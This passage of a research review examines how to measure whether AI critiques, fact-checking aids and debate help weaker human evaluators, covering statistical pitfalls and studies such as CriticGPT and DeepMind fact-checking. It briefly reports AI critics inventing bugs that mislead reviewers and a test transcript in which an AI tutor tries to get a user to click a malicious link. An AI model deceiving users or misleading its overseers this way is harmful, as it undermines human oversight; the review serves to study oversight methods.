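Researchers can avoid this error by sorting raters on one set of items and measuring the aid's effect on others. In the example, the researcher would use the first 20 answers only to divide the raters into halves. Each half would then judge a second set without the checklist and a third set with it. Both halves would score about 70 percent on both sets, so the checklist's effect would correctly be measured as zero. Alternatively, the researcher can use a randomised control group that works without the checklist. Its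 low scorers would also appear to gain 8 points, and the researcher can subtract this from the gain among low scorers who used the checklist.

Researchers who studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays showed how much the choice of items can matter. They wanted to know whether radiologists who made larger errors on their own benefited more from an AI's predictions. If *u* is a radiologist's true unaided error, *a* the true error with AI and *e* the chance part of the measured unaided error, the simple method estimates this slope:

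[Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)]

The Var(e) in the numerator comes from regression to the mean, and it makes the slope positive even if benefit is unrelated to skill. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, the slope was 0.357 and highly significant. Each extra point of unaided error, on a scale from 0 to 100, seemed to bring 0.357 points more benefit. They then measured a radiologist's benefit on one X-ray at a time and skill on that person's other unaided readings. The slope was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

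This does not prove that skill is irrelevant to benefit, only that the data no longer gave clear evidence of a link.

### Correcting for noisy skill scores

The Var(e) in the denominator causes a different error, called attenuation, which remains after the researcher separates the items. Because some raters land in the wrong group by luck, the groups differ less in true skill than in measured skill, and any real difference in benefit looks smaller. The observed slope equals the true one multiplied by

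λ = Var(true skill) / [Var(true skill) + Var(luck)]

Suppose evaluators' true accuracy averages 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The reliability of their baseline scores, λ, is then about 0.38 with 20 baseline items and about 0.71 with 80. If each extra point of skill reduced an aid's benefit by half a point, a study with 20 baseline items would estimate a reduction of only about 0.19 points.

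Dividing the slope by λ corrects for attenuation, but only after the researcher has dealt with regression to the mean. The radiologists' misleading slope of 0.357 already included this correction. Without it the slope was 0.309, so correcting for attenuation had made the distortion from regression to the mean look worse.

For studies with only one test before and one after, Chiolero and colleagues recommend Blomqvist's method, which handles both errors. If *b* is the slope of improvement on baseline score and *k* is the share of baseline variance due to luck, the corrected slope is (b + k) / (1 − k). With the useless checklist and 20 baseline items, *k* is about 0.62 and *b* about −0.62, so the corrected slope is zero. In their simulations of children's body mass index, the method was accurate on average only when *k* was right. Researchers who score answers as right or wrong can estimate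 *k* fairly easily, because the variance due to luck is roughly p(1 − p)/n for a rater of accuracy *p* on *n* items.

*Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) introduced another correction, obviously related instrumental variables (ORIV). A researcher splits each rater's baseline items into two halves and scores each half. Both scores reflect the rater's true skill, but luck affects each one separately. The researcher uses one score to predict the other, relates the predicted score to how much the rater benefits from help on separate items, then repeats this with the halves swapped.

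Caplin and colleagues had 80 baseline photographs for each participant in their age-guessing experiment, and their appendix repeats the analysis over 10,000 random splits. Before the correction, a participant whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 2.16 points less from the AI, with a standard error of 0.57. The correction more than doubled this difference, to 4.82 points, but nearly quadrupled the standard error, to 2.11.

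Noise in one measure can also create a false effect for another. Caplin and colleagues initially found that participants gained 1.01 points less from the AI for each additional standard deviation in intelligence score. After the correction, the difference was 0.01. The intelligence score may have captured the part of accuracy that the baseline test had measured badly. Gillen and colleagues warn that errors like this can lead a whole field to report known effects as new. If a study of annotators finds that Need for Cognition predicts benefit "after controlling for skill", readers should check how many items the skill score was based on.

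### Effects on individuals and unexpected groups

A rater may judge hundreds of answers, so a researcher can estimate the aid's effect on one person, which is rarely possible in medicine. But with 80 aided and 80 unaided answers, the standard error of that estimate is about 7 percentage points. Some scores will fall by chance, so counting the raters whose scores fell would exaggerate how many the aid made worse.

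Empirical Bayes shrinkage corrects each rater's estimated effect by pulling it towards the average, and it moves noisier estimates further. Suppose an aid's true effects average +4 points across raters, with a standard deviation of 5, and each rater's estimate has a standard error of 7. The rater's own estimate then gets a weight of 25 / (25 + 49), or about 0.34, and the average gets the rest. A rater whose accuracy appeared to fall by 12 points would have a corrected effect of about −1.4 points.

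Shrinkage improves the estimate for each rater but gives a poor count of how many raters lost accuracy. If the effects in this example are normally distributed, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 5, the aid makes 21 percent of raters less accurate. The raw estimates are negative for 32 percent of raters and the shrunken estimates for only 8 percent. The researcher should therefore estimate the proportion from the fitted distribution. Researchers who do not want to assume a particular shape can use tests based on the random assignment. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) develops these tests further.

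Researchers may not know in advance which characteristics matter. They can search for them with a causal tree, which repeatedly divides evaluators into groups that the help affects differently, perhaps first by baseline accuracy and then by speed. A causal forest averages many such trees. With enough possible divisions, the estimated effects will differ between some groups by chance. An "honest" tree accounts for this by choosing the divisions on one part of the data and estimating the effects on another. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* recommends this method for forming groups.

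Sorted group effects provide a simpler check. The researcher trains any type of model on half the evaluators to predict who will benefit, then sorts the other half into fifths by predicted benefit. If the aid's measured effect is no larger in the top fifth than in the bottom fifth, the model has not found a useful predictor. Both approaches need many evaluators, so they are a poor choice for a study with 60.

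Finding that one group benefits less does not show why. Bedoya and colleagues point out that an experiment randomises the treatment but not the characteristics of the people who receive it. Annotators with low baseline scores may also be the most rushed, and the rush, rather than low skill, may stop them from using a critique. Researchers can't randomly assign skill, but they can test this explanation by randomly assigning deadlines.

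### Sample size and false contrasts

Detecting a difference between two groups' gains takes a much larger sample than detecting an average gain. A researcher can estimate the average effect by comparing two halves of the sample, but has to compare four quarters to see whether the effect differs between weaker and stronger evaluators, which doubles the standard error. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, the study needs four times the precision and therefore 16 times as many people. A study that needs 100 evaluators to detect an average gain of 4 points would need about 1,600 to detect that one group gained 5 and the other 3.

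The most worrying pattern, in which help raises average accuracy but lowers the accuracy of weaker evaluators, is easier to detect. If the weaker and stronger groups are equally large, this pattern can occur only when the effects on the two groups differ by more than twice the average effect. A study large enough to detect the average effect will usually detect that difference too. The study may still be unable to show that the weaker group lost accuracy, because a drop of 1 point is hard to distinguish from no change.

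Researchers with small samples often report that an aid had a significant effect in one group and not in the other, but this does not test whether the effects differ. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* gives an example from a study of a job-training programme. The estimated effect on earnings was 1.71 (standard error 0.74) for people who had no earnings before the programme and 1.69 (standard error 1.31) for people who did. Only the first effect was significant, although the two were almost identical. The correct test uses the difference between them, 0.02, which has a standard error of about 1.5.

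### Ceilings and the choice of scale

An evaluator who already gets 98 percent of the items right can gain at most 2 points. On easy items, an aid may therefore seem to help only weak evaluators. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) treats this ceiling and regression to the mean as separate effects in its model of students' midterm and final scores. The ceiling compresses high scores, while regression to the mean means that a student who was lucky on the midterm tends to score lower on the final.

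Harder items make it easier to measure whether help widens the gap. Caplin and colleagues used pilot tests to remove photographs that nearly everyone judged correctly or that most people got wrong. However, the remaining items no longer represent ordinary work, where many answers are easy.

Whether the gap widens can also depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose an aid raises strong evaluators from 90 to 95 percent and weak ones from 60 to 70. In percentage points, the gap narrows from 30 to 25. But the strong evaluators halve their errors, while the weak ones cut theirs by only a quarter. Many statistical models use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and on that scale the gap widens, because the strong evaluators gain 0.75 and the weak ones 0.44.

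In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, less educated participants gained more from AI in both percentage points and log-odds. With AI, the share who found the cause of a problem rose from 49.5 to 84.1 percent among less educated participants and from 64.7 to 88.1 percent among more educated ones, so the less educated group gained 11.2 percentage points more. Its gain was also larger in log-odds, about 1.69 compared with 1.40, though the difference was proportionally smaller.

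Percentage points suit a developer who considers every wrong label equally harmful. Log-odds may be better for predicting an aid's effect on harder or easier items, where all the percentages will shift. A researcher should choose the scale before seeing the data, because the result could depend on it. Changing the scale cannot reverse a finding that strong evaluators improved and weak ones got worse, because a fall in accuracy is a fall on either scale.

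### Who is missing from the data

Many studies exclude people whose results are needed to detect harm. Recruiters may accept only annotators who pass a skills test, and researchers may discard participants who fail attention checks or answer very quickly. These filters make the data cleaner, but they remove the least skilled, least motivated and most rushed people.

In the example of widening with loss, a skills test that excluded three quarters of the weaker half would have raised the average gain from 4 points to 8.8. The study would have overstated the benefit, and the loss among weaker evaluators would have been harder to notice because few of them remained.

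A filter causes a worse problem when it removes different kinds of people from the aided and unaided groups. Suppose researchers test a compulsory 30-second pause and discard anyone who rates answers in under 15 seconds. They will remove careless raters from the unaided group but none from the group that had to pause, so the pause will look less useful than it is.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) acknowledges a possible case of this. Participants solved 12 fraction problems, either with or without AI, and then three more on their own. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final three, against 74 percent for the others. The researchers excluded people who could not solve basic fraction problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by submitting the AI's answers. Some of the 17-point difference may therefore come from weak participants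 who stayed in the AI group but were excluded from the other.

Researchers can avoid this by excluding people based only on information from before random assignment, and by reporting results for everyone they assigned. But even a filter that treats both groups equally changes which people the results describe.

### A design for an oversight study

Suppose a developer wants to know whether machine-written critiques help its annotators judge factual answers like the one about the Eiffel Tower. It recruits 1,000 people from the workforce that would use the critiques, without excluding workers who are slow, hasty or inaccurate. Experts establish the correct verdict for every answer beforehand.

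Each annotator first judges 40 answers alone and rates their confidence in each judgment. The researchers sort the annotators into thirds by baseline score and, within each third, randomly assign half to receive critiques. Everyone then judges 60 new answers, drawn at random from a pool of 600, with the pay and deadlines of normal work. The critiques are wrong as often as they would be in real use. The researchers record which critiques are wrong to estimate how readily each third accepts good and bad advice.

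A crossover design, in which everyone works both with and without critiques, would need fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, on clinical trials for pain, recommends such designs but warns that they may not work when a treatment has lasting effects. Annotators may learn from critiques or come to depend on them, and either would change their later unaided work. Comparing separate groups, one with critiques and one without, avoids this problem.

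The sample size needed depends on how much scores vary. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points and the critiques' effects have one of 6, the scores of annotators with similar baselines will have a standard deviation on the 60 new answers of about 8 points without critiques and 10 with them. Each third contains about 167 people per group, so the standard error of the effect in the weakest third is the square root of (8² + 10²) / 167, or about 1 point. The difference in effect between the weakest and strongest thirds has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

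The number of answers matters too, because a critique may help annotators judge one answer and mislead them on another. If the effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 15 points, using 600 answers contributes a standard error of about 0.6 points, which brings the total for the weakest third to about 1.2. With only 50 answers, that contribution would be over 2 points, and recruiting more annotators would not reduce it.

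Before collecting data, the researchers publish their analysis plan. It names the effect on the weakest third, in percentage points, as the main result and the change in the gap as the second. It also sets a harm threshold, such as a loss of 3 points, based on what extra wrong labels would cost the developer. If the entire 95 percent confidence interval lies below −3, the critiques fail. If it lies above −3, the study has ruled out a loss of that size. Otherwise the question remains open. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly proposes a protocol that can label an effect "unresolved", so that an inconclusive result isn't mistaken for evidence of safety.

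If the critiques had no effect on the weakest third, this study would have nearly a three-in-four chance of ruling out a 3-point loss. With 60 annotators, the same design would have only 10 people per group in that third. The confidence interval would extend about 8 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would not rule out a 7-point loss.

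## Experiments with AI critiques and fact-checking help

Researchers who test AI critiques and fact-checking tools mostly want to know whether the tools help on average. Their experiments give only indirect evidence about weaker evaluators. Some of that evidence is still useful, because several teams recorded when the AI was wrong and one repeated its test after the raters had improved.

### Critiques at OpenAI

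In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. For example, one critique pointed out that a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. Labelers who saw model-written critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than labelers who worked alone. When people had written summaries to mislead, labelers with critiques found the planted flaws 50 percent more often.

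Most of the flaws that assisted labelers reported came directly from the model. They took about as many flaws from it as unassisted labelers found alone, so they must have added only about half that many of their own. A labeler who would have found few flaws alone could therefore report nearly as many as a more diligent one, which would narrow the gap between them. But the experiment counted flaws and did not test whether labelers judged the summaries correctly.

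The main results pool all labelers, so they don't show how the effect differed between them. Saunders and colleagues released samples from the experiment, but these would allow a breakdown by labeler only if each critique can be matched to a labeler.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques identifying bugs in ChatGPT's code. To create hard cases with known answers, they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs and describe each one. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, typically spent about 50 minutes on a review and could run the code. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who started from scratch, but their reviews were no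 more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial criticisms much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its drafts removed only some of these errors and trivial points, so their reviews contained fewer than CriticGPT's but more than unaided reviews. The models that caught more real bugs also reported more nonexistent ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by making critiques longer or shorter, but did not know which balance would help annotators most. They warn that a nonexistent bug in a critique could lead a reviewer to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

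A review's comprehensiveness doesn't reveal whether the reviewer included invented bugs. Suppose CriticGPT lists four bugs, one of them invented. A careful contractor tests all four and deletes the invented one, while a hurried contractor submits the list unread. Both reviews contain the three real bugs, so they look equally comprehensive unless false claims are also counted, and the hurried contractor may even have improved more. The critiques could therefore narrow the gap between contractors in real bugs found while widening the gap in false bugs reported.

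McAleese and colleagues believe contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they lacked specialised knowledge, such as knowledge of a particular software library. A draft critique immediately makes up for a short review, but it may not make up for missing knowledge, since a contractor who doesn't know the library may also be unable to tell whether the critique is right.

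In another test, contractors reviewed ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had called flawless but in which the critic had found a problem. They agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down "flawless" answers this much 6 percent of the time. Part of the difference arose because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers. The main results do not separate contractors by skill or experience, so it is unknown whether the less experienced ones gained more from CriticGPT or believed more of the problems it invented.

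### Nine forms of help with fact-checking

The Google DeepMind experiment by Jain and colleagues tested many forms of help on a single fact-checking task. The 1,918 sentences to be checked came from answers that Gemini models gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged every sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. In the first wave, 475 participants worked alone and judged 75.1 percent of sentences correctly on average.

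The AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained what the evidence implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. The AI did worse than people on the 280 doubtful sentences, where no more than 62 percent of the runs agreed.

For the second wave, the researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output, along with warnings that it could be wrong. The table shows the accuracy of three of these groups on the 280 doubtful sentences.

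| Help | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 percent is calculated from the other figures in its row. In a chart caption, the paper also gives 69.3 percent for the unaided group, but 67.3 percent fits its separate results for right and wrong verdicts. With 67.3 percent as the baseline, evidence added 6 points.

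Evidence was the only form of help that produced a statistically significant gain on the doubtful sentences. Raters reached 68.7 percent with search results that had no selected quotations, and 64.9 percent with a short debate in which the AI argued for both verdicts. Neither figure differed significantly from the unaided one. Verdicts with reasoning helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

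According to rough estimates from the acceptance model, raters given evidence, reasoning and verdicts corrected about half of the mistakes they would have made where the AI was right (*a* ≈ 0.51), and gave up about a quarter of their correct answers where it was wrong (*b* ≈ 0.27). With evidence alone, *a* was about 0.28 and *b* was no higher than zero. On average, then, the raters could tell good verdicts from bad ones to some extent.

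But these averages could hide large differences between raters. Suppose all raters are equally accurate alone, 27 percent of them copy every verdict, and the rest accept a verdict only when it is right. The copiers' accuracy would fall by about 7 points, to the AI's 60.5 percent, and the others' would rise by about 6. The group's average would rise by about 2.5 points, as it did in the experiment. The results fit equally well if all raters deferred to the AI at similar rates and all gained a little. A researcher would need each rater's record to tell these cases apart.

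The finding that evidence did no harm also may not extend to misleading quotations, which the experiment did not isolate. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but the quotations it selected could be sound even when the verdict was wrong. In those cases, the raters may have been looking at good evidence that the AI had misread.

All nine forms of help slowed raters down. Raters took the longest with search results alone, and they also took much longer with evidence than with no help. They had instructions to put quality before quantity, so the results may not hold for annotators on tight deadlines, who might not open the linked pages.

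### Paying for accuracy

Jain and colleagues also tested whether motivation matters by offering three further groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for judging at least 80 percent of sentences correctly. Unaided raters with the bonus scored 68.9 percent on the doubtful sentences, hardly more than the 67.3 percent scored by those without it. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, they scored 67.1 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for those without the bonus, though this difference only just reached statistical significance.

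The bonus did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI. Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters, even when both groups could earn the bonus. If raters had been copying verdicts merely to save effort, the bonus should have made some difference, so they may have believed the verdicts.

Evidence raised accuracy by 6 points without the bonus and by 3.5 points with it, from 68.9 to 72.4 percent. The smaller gain was not statistically significant, but the experiment cannot show that motivation changed the benefit of evidence. The gains were 0.31 and 0.13 in log-odds, and the difference of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.19. Even so, Jain and colleagues suggest that their assistant may be less useful to better raters, which would mean that less motivated raters gain more.

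### When the raters got better

The strongest result against the widening hypothesis came from a later wave with the same pool of raters, who had by then practised on this task and on similar ones for other teams. Without assistance, they judged 82.7 percent of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent in the first wave. Their accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose from 67.3 to 74.1 percent.

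Evidence no longer gave these practised raters a significant advantage. The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. In the earlier wave, raters with the full display had scored slightly above the unaided group. If the less practised raters represent weaker evaluators and the practised ones stronger evaluators, the full display shrank the gap between them from 6.8 points to less than 3, mostly by lowering the stronger raters' accuracy.

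Deference to the AI could explain the decline. On the doubtful sentences, the AI was about 7 points less accurate than the unpractised raters and nearly 14 points less accurate than the practised ones. If practised raters deferred to the AI in 30 percent of disagreements, regardless of who was right, they would lose 4.1 points, which matches the result. The expertise reversal effect remains a possible explanation, because Jain and colleagues separate right from wrong verdicts only for the earlier wave.

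This comparison is much weaker than an experiment on skill would be, because the researchers did not assign raters to different skill levels. The raters changed over time, and so did other things. People who kept returning may have differed from those who left. Raters in the later wave could join several of its experiments, so some "unaided" raters may have learned from the assistant shortly before. Raters in that wave had also had more chances to find out how far to trust the assistant.

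The decline in the benefit of evidence is also statistically uncertain. The earlier gain was 0.31 in log-odds (standard error 0.14), while the later estimate, from majority votes on a slightly larger set of doubtful sentences, was 0.08 (standard error 0.18). The two measures are not strictly comparable, but their difference is about equal to its standard error. The change in the effect of the full display is better supported, since it went from slightly positive to clearly negative.

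Practice also makes the paper's most favourable result harder to interpret. When the AI labelled the sentences it was confident about and raters with evidence voted on the rest, 91.3 percent of all sentences were labelled correctly, compared with 89.3 percent when the raters were unaided. But the unaided votes came from the first wave, and the votes with evidence came from a later experiment open to everyone who had taken part before. In the final wave, where both groups had practice, the figures were 90.5 percent with evidence and 90.3 percent without.

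Jain and colleagues do not report effects by rater or mention releasing the individual ratings, but their records might still show whether the effects differed between raters. They spread people from the unaided first wave evenly across the ten groups of the second, so a returning rater's first-wave score could provide a measure of skill separate from the measure of benefit. Each score would rest on about 28 sentences, so it would be noisy but still of some use. The raters also stated their confidence in every judgment, though the researchers left these answers out of the analysis. Those answers could show whether poorly calibrated raters were the ones who followed wrong verdicts.

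### Two suggested answers instead of one

Rishub Jain, a lead author on that paper, later directed a test on a wider range of tasks. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required specialised knowledge or reading long stories, while others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. On the questions in the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time and individual participants 43.5 percent.

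The researchers then gave people help with the questions the AI was least confident about. One group of 46 participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, accuracy was 28.4 percent without this help and 38.3 percent with it. The AI alone scored 37.7 percent.

Where the AI's main answer was right, the help raised accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. Where it was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance and note that participants adopted an AI suggestion 61 percent of the time even when the model was wrong. But average accuracy on those questions did not fall, as it would have if over-reliance had made participants lose correct answers. The gain of 17.4 points is also not clearly larger than the gain of 5.3, since the difference has a standard error of about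 7 points.

On individual questions, suggestions seemed to help when they made an answer easier to check, for example by giving readers of a long story something specific to look for. Wrong suggestions seemed to do harm on tedious questions that a careful person could have solved alone, because they offered a way to avoid the work. This would hurt diligent raters only if the suggestions tempted them to stop being diligent. Participants also tended to trust the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

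Another group had help from GPT-5-mini, which broke each question into about nine smaller ones, asked people to answer those it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer. This worked fairly well for questions that required a chain of separate facts, but it failed on all 17 test questions about suspicious behaviour. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the tutor was suspicious. An aid like this removes a strong evaluator's advantage, because the evaluator never sees the question they could have answered.

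Xu and colleagues allowed participants in every group, including the unaided one, to use the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively. Some of the "unaided" answers may therefore reflect help from another chatbot, which would make the measured benefit too small.

The paper doesn't report effects for individual raters, but the data are available on request and might show how much individuals varied. But to find out whether weaker participants gained more, a researcher would need an unaided score for each of the 46 people who saw suggestions, and a group of that size could reveal only a very large difference.

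### Research that confirms the wrong answer

A human-AI team can outperform both its members even if nobody evaluates the AI's answers. Suppose two raters take a two-option test, and one is sure of the answer to 20 percent of the questions and the other to 4 percent. If they guess on the rest, they score 60 and 52 percent. If they copy an AI that is right on 75 percent of the questions they don't know, they score 80 and 76 percent. Both beat the AI's 75 percent, and the gap between them has halved. Yet they could spot the AI's mistakes only on questions they already knew the answer to.

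In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspect that this strategy partly explains an influential 2022 result. Bowman and others had found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts for general-knowledge questions, participants who reached the right answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one. Longer questioning did not seem to help, but people may have asked more when a question was harder, so the transcripts cannot show that the extra messages did harm. For questions about long stories, the length of the conversation made no significant difference.

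In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was in fact right on 75 percent of the questions.

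Half of the participants also received six research questions written by the same model to help them check its answer. Some were concrete, such as an instruction to look up the exact meaning of a Lojban verb, but others were vague, such as whether any nuances of the language could affect the translation. Subject experts later examined the lists for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39 percent of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

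The lists did not help. Participants with them answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 74 percent for participants without them. Someone who copied GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75 percent.

Participants in both groups grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants became surer when they found nothing that contradicted the answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". In this experiment, the wrong belief came from the AI's answer, which every participant saw, rather than from a personal misconception.

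The participants had some ability to detect mistakes, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The lists reduced this ability. People who had them were just as easily persuaded by wrong answers as people without them, but less easily persuaded by right ones. In the acceptance model, the lists lowered *a* and did not change *b*.

Scores varied more among people who had the lists, with a standard deviation of 6 points compared with 4. If the lists had changed everyone's accuracy by the same amount, the spread would have stayed the same, so the difference hints that the lists affected people differently. But the people without lists may have scored alike because most of them followed GPT-4, and random departures from its answers would widen the spread. The figures do not show that the lists hurt any particular kind of person.

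*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, reports that the pay and instructions changed partway through the experiment. The first 67 participants earned the same for right and wrong answers, and among them the lists lowered accuracy from 74 to 72 percent. The other 39 received rewritten instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and those with the lists scored 75 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without. Paying for correct answers may have stopped the lists from lowering accuracy, but the researchers did not assign the pay schemes at random, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

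The extended version also gives more detail on a preliminary experiment in which 192 people questioned a weaker model, GPT-3.5, about four questions each. Their accuracy was 71 percent, below the model's own 75 percent. Participants with better numeracy were somewhat more accurate, but numeracy did not significantly predict results once the analysis accounted for other factors. Half the participants also received arguments for both answers, but Recchia and colleagues did not report whether numeracy changed the effect of this help.

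In the main experiment, experience in law, medicine or invented languages did not significantly predict accuracy. The paper does not report whether experienced participants used the lists better. Other researchers may be able to check, since the paper links to its code and data. They could use participants' first estimates, given before seeing GPT-4's answer, as an unaided measure of skill. To avoid regression to the mean, they would have to measure skill on some of the 48 questions and benefit from the lists on the rest.

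Even then, the data may contain too few strong evaluators to compare with weak ones. In the group without lists, the average first estimate was equivalent to about 53 percent confidence in the right answer, barely above chance.

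## Debate experiments and differences between judges

Judges who hear both sides of a debate can't simply copy a single AI verdict, which removes one way to rely too much on AI. In a typical trial, the judge reads a question with two possible answers, picks one and states their confidence. Two AI models then argue for opposite answers over about three rounds, and the judge answers again. The researchers know the right answer and record how often judges choose it.

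Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They often assign the answer at random, so the consultant is wrong about half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. In the acceptance model, advice that is right 50 percent of the time harms any judge who follows it indiscriminately and would have scored above 50 percent alone. A debate format that beats consultancy could therefore still be worse than an ordinary AI assistant, or than no help at all.

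Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2023 Michael and others gave debaters a text that the judge could not read, and debate beat consultancy. Khan and others (2024) confirmed this and found that more persuasive debaters helped judges more. Kenton and others (2024) included tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and on those tasks debate did not reliably beat letting an AI judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. The short debate in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment did not help raters.

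### Judges who start with a wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed verdicts from 507 people, each of whom judged one case. The cases concerned ten scientific and technological developments. For supersonic aircraft, for example, participants first chose between two general statements, that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific claims, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research and gave up. Participants chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

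Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 who had a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group before either received any help, so part of its 16-point gain may reflect an unlucky start. Two other groups read a debate in the same way before discussing it. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, and this gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than 16.

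In the main condition, judges with the wrong general belief improved from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, and judges with the correct one improved from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. Neither change was significant on its own. The table combines the three groups, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
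|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 181 | 64.6% | 70.2% | 24 of 64 | 14 of 117 |
| Wrong | 143 | 28.0% | 44.1% | 34 of 103 | 11 of 40 |

Debate narrowed the gap between the two groups from about 37 points to 26. The change of 10.6 points has a standard error of about 5.6, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Carro and colleagues sorted people by their answer to a separate question, which largely avoids error from regression to the mean.

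Misinformed judges gained more from the debate than the other judges because 72 percent of their first answers were wrong, so they had few right answers to lose. They were no better at following the debate: they corrected 33 percent of their wrong answers and gave up 28 percent of their right ones, so they could hardly tell which answers needed changing. The other judges corrected 38 percent and gave up only 12 percent. If 60 percent of the misinformed judges' first answers had been right, the same rates of changing their minds would have lowered their score by about 3 points. Even after the debate, they scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

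Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether they had learned anything they could reuse. Judges with the wrong general belief scored 31.3 percent on the first question, before the debate, and 47.9 percent on the new one afterwards. Judges with the correct belief scored 73.2 and 70.7 percent. Overall, judges scored 58.4 percent on the new question, which was not reliably better than guessing.

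Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people to obtain these 507 verdicts. They dropped participants who failed an attention check or finished very quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the two belief groups. Their results therefore apply mainly to people who lacked knowledge but were paying attention.

### Confidence before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues found that judges who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more than confident judges, whichever cutoff they used to separate the two groups. The difference was not statistically significant at any cutoff.

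In an earlier experiment with similar results, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among judges who were wrong before the debate, those with a confidence of 40 or less out of 100 corrected themselves afterward 62 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for those with a confidence of 70 or more. Low- and high-confidence judges gave up right answers at similar rates, 12 and 13 percent. In the acceptance model, misplaced confidence thus lowered *a* and left *b* about the same, as expected for someone with a firm but wrong prior belief.

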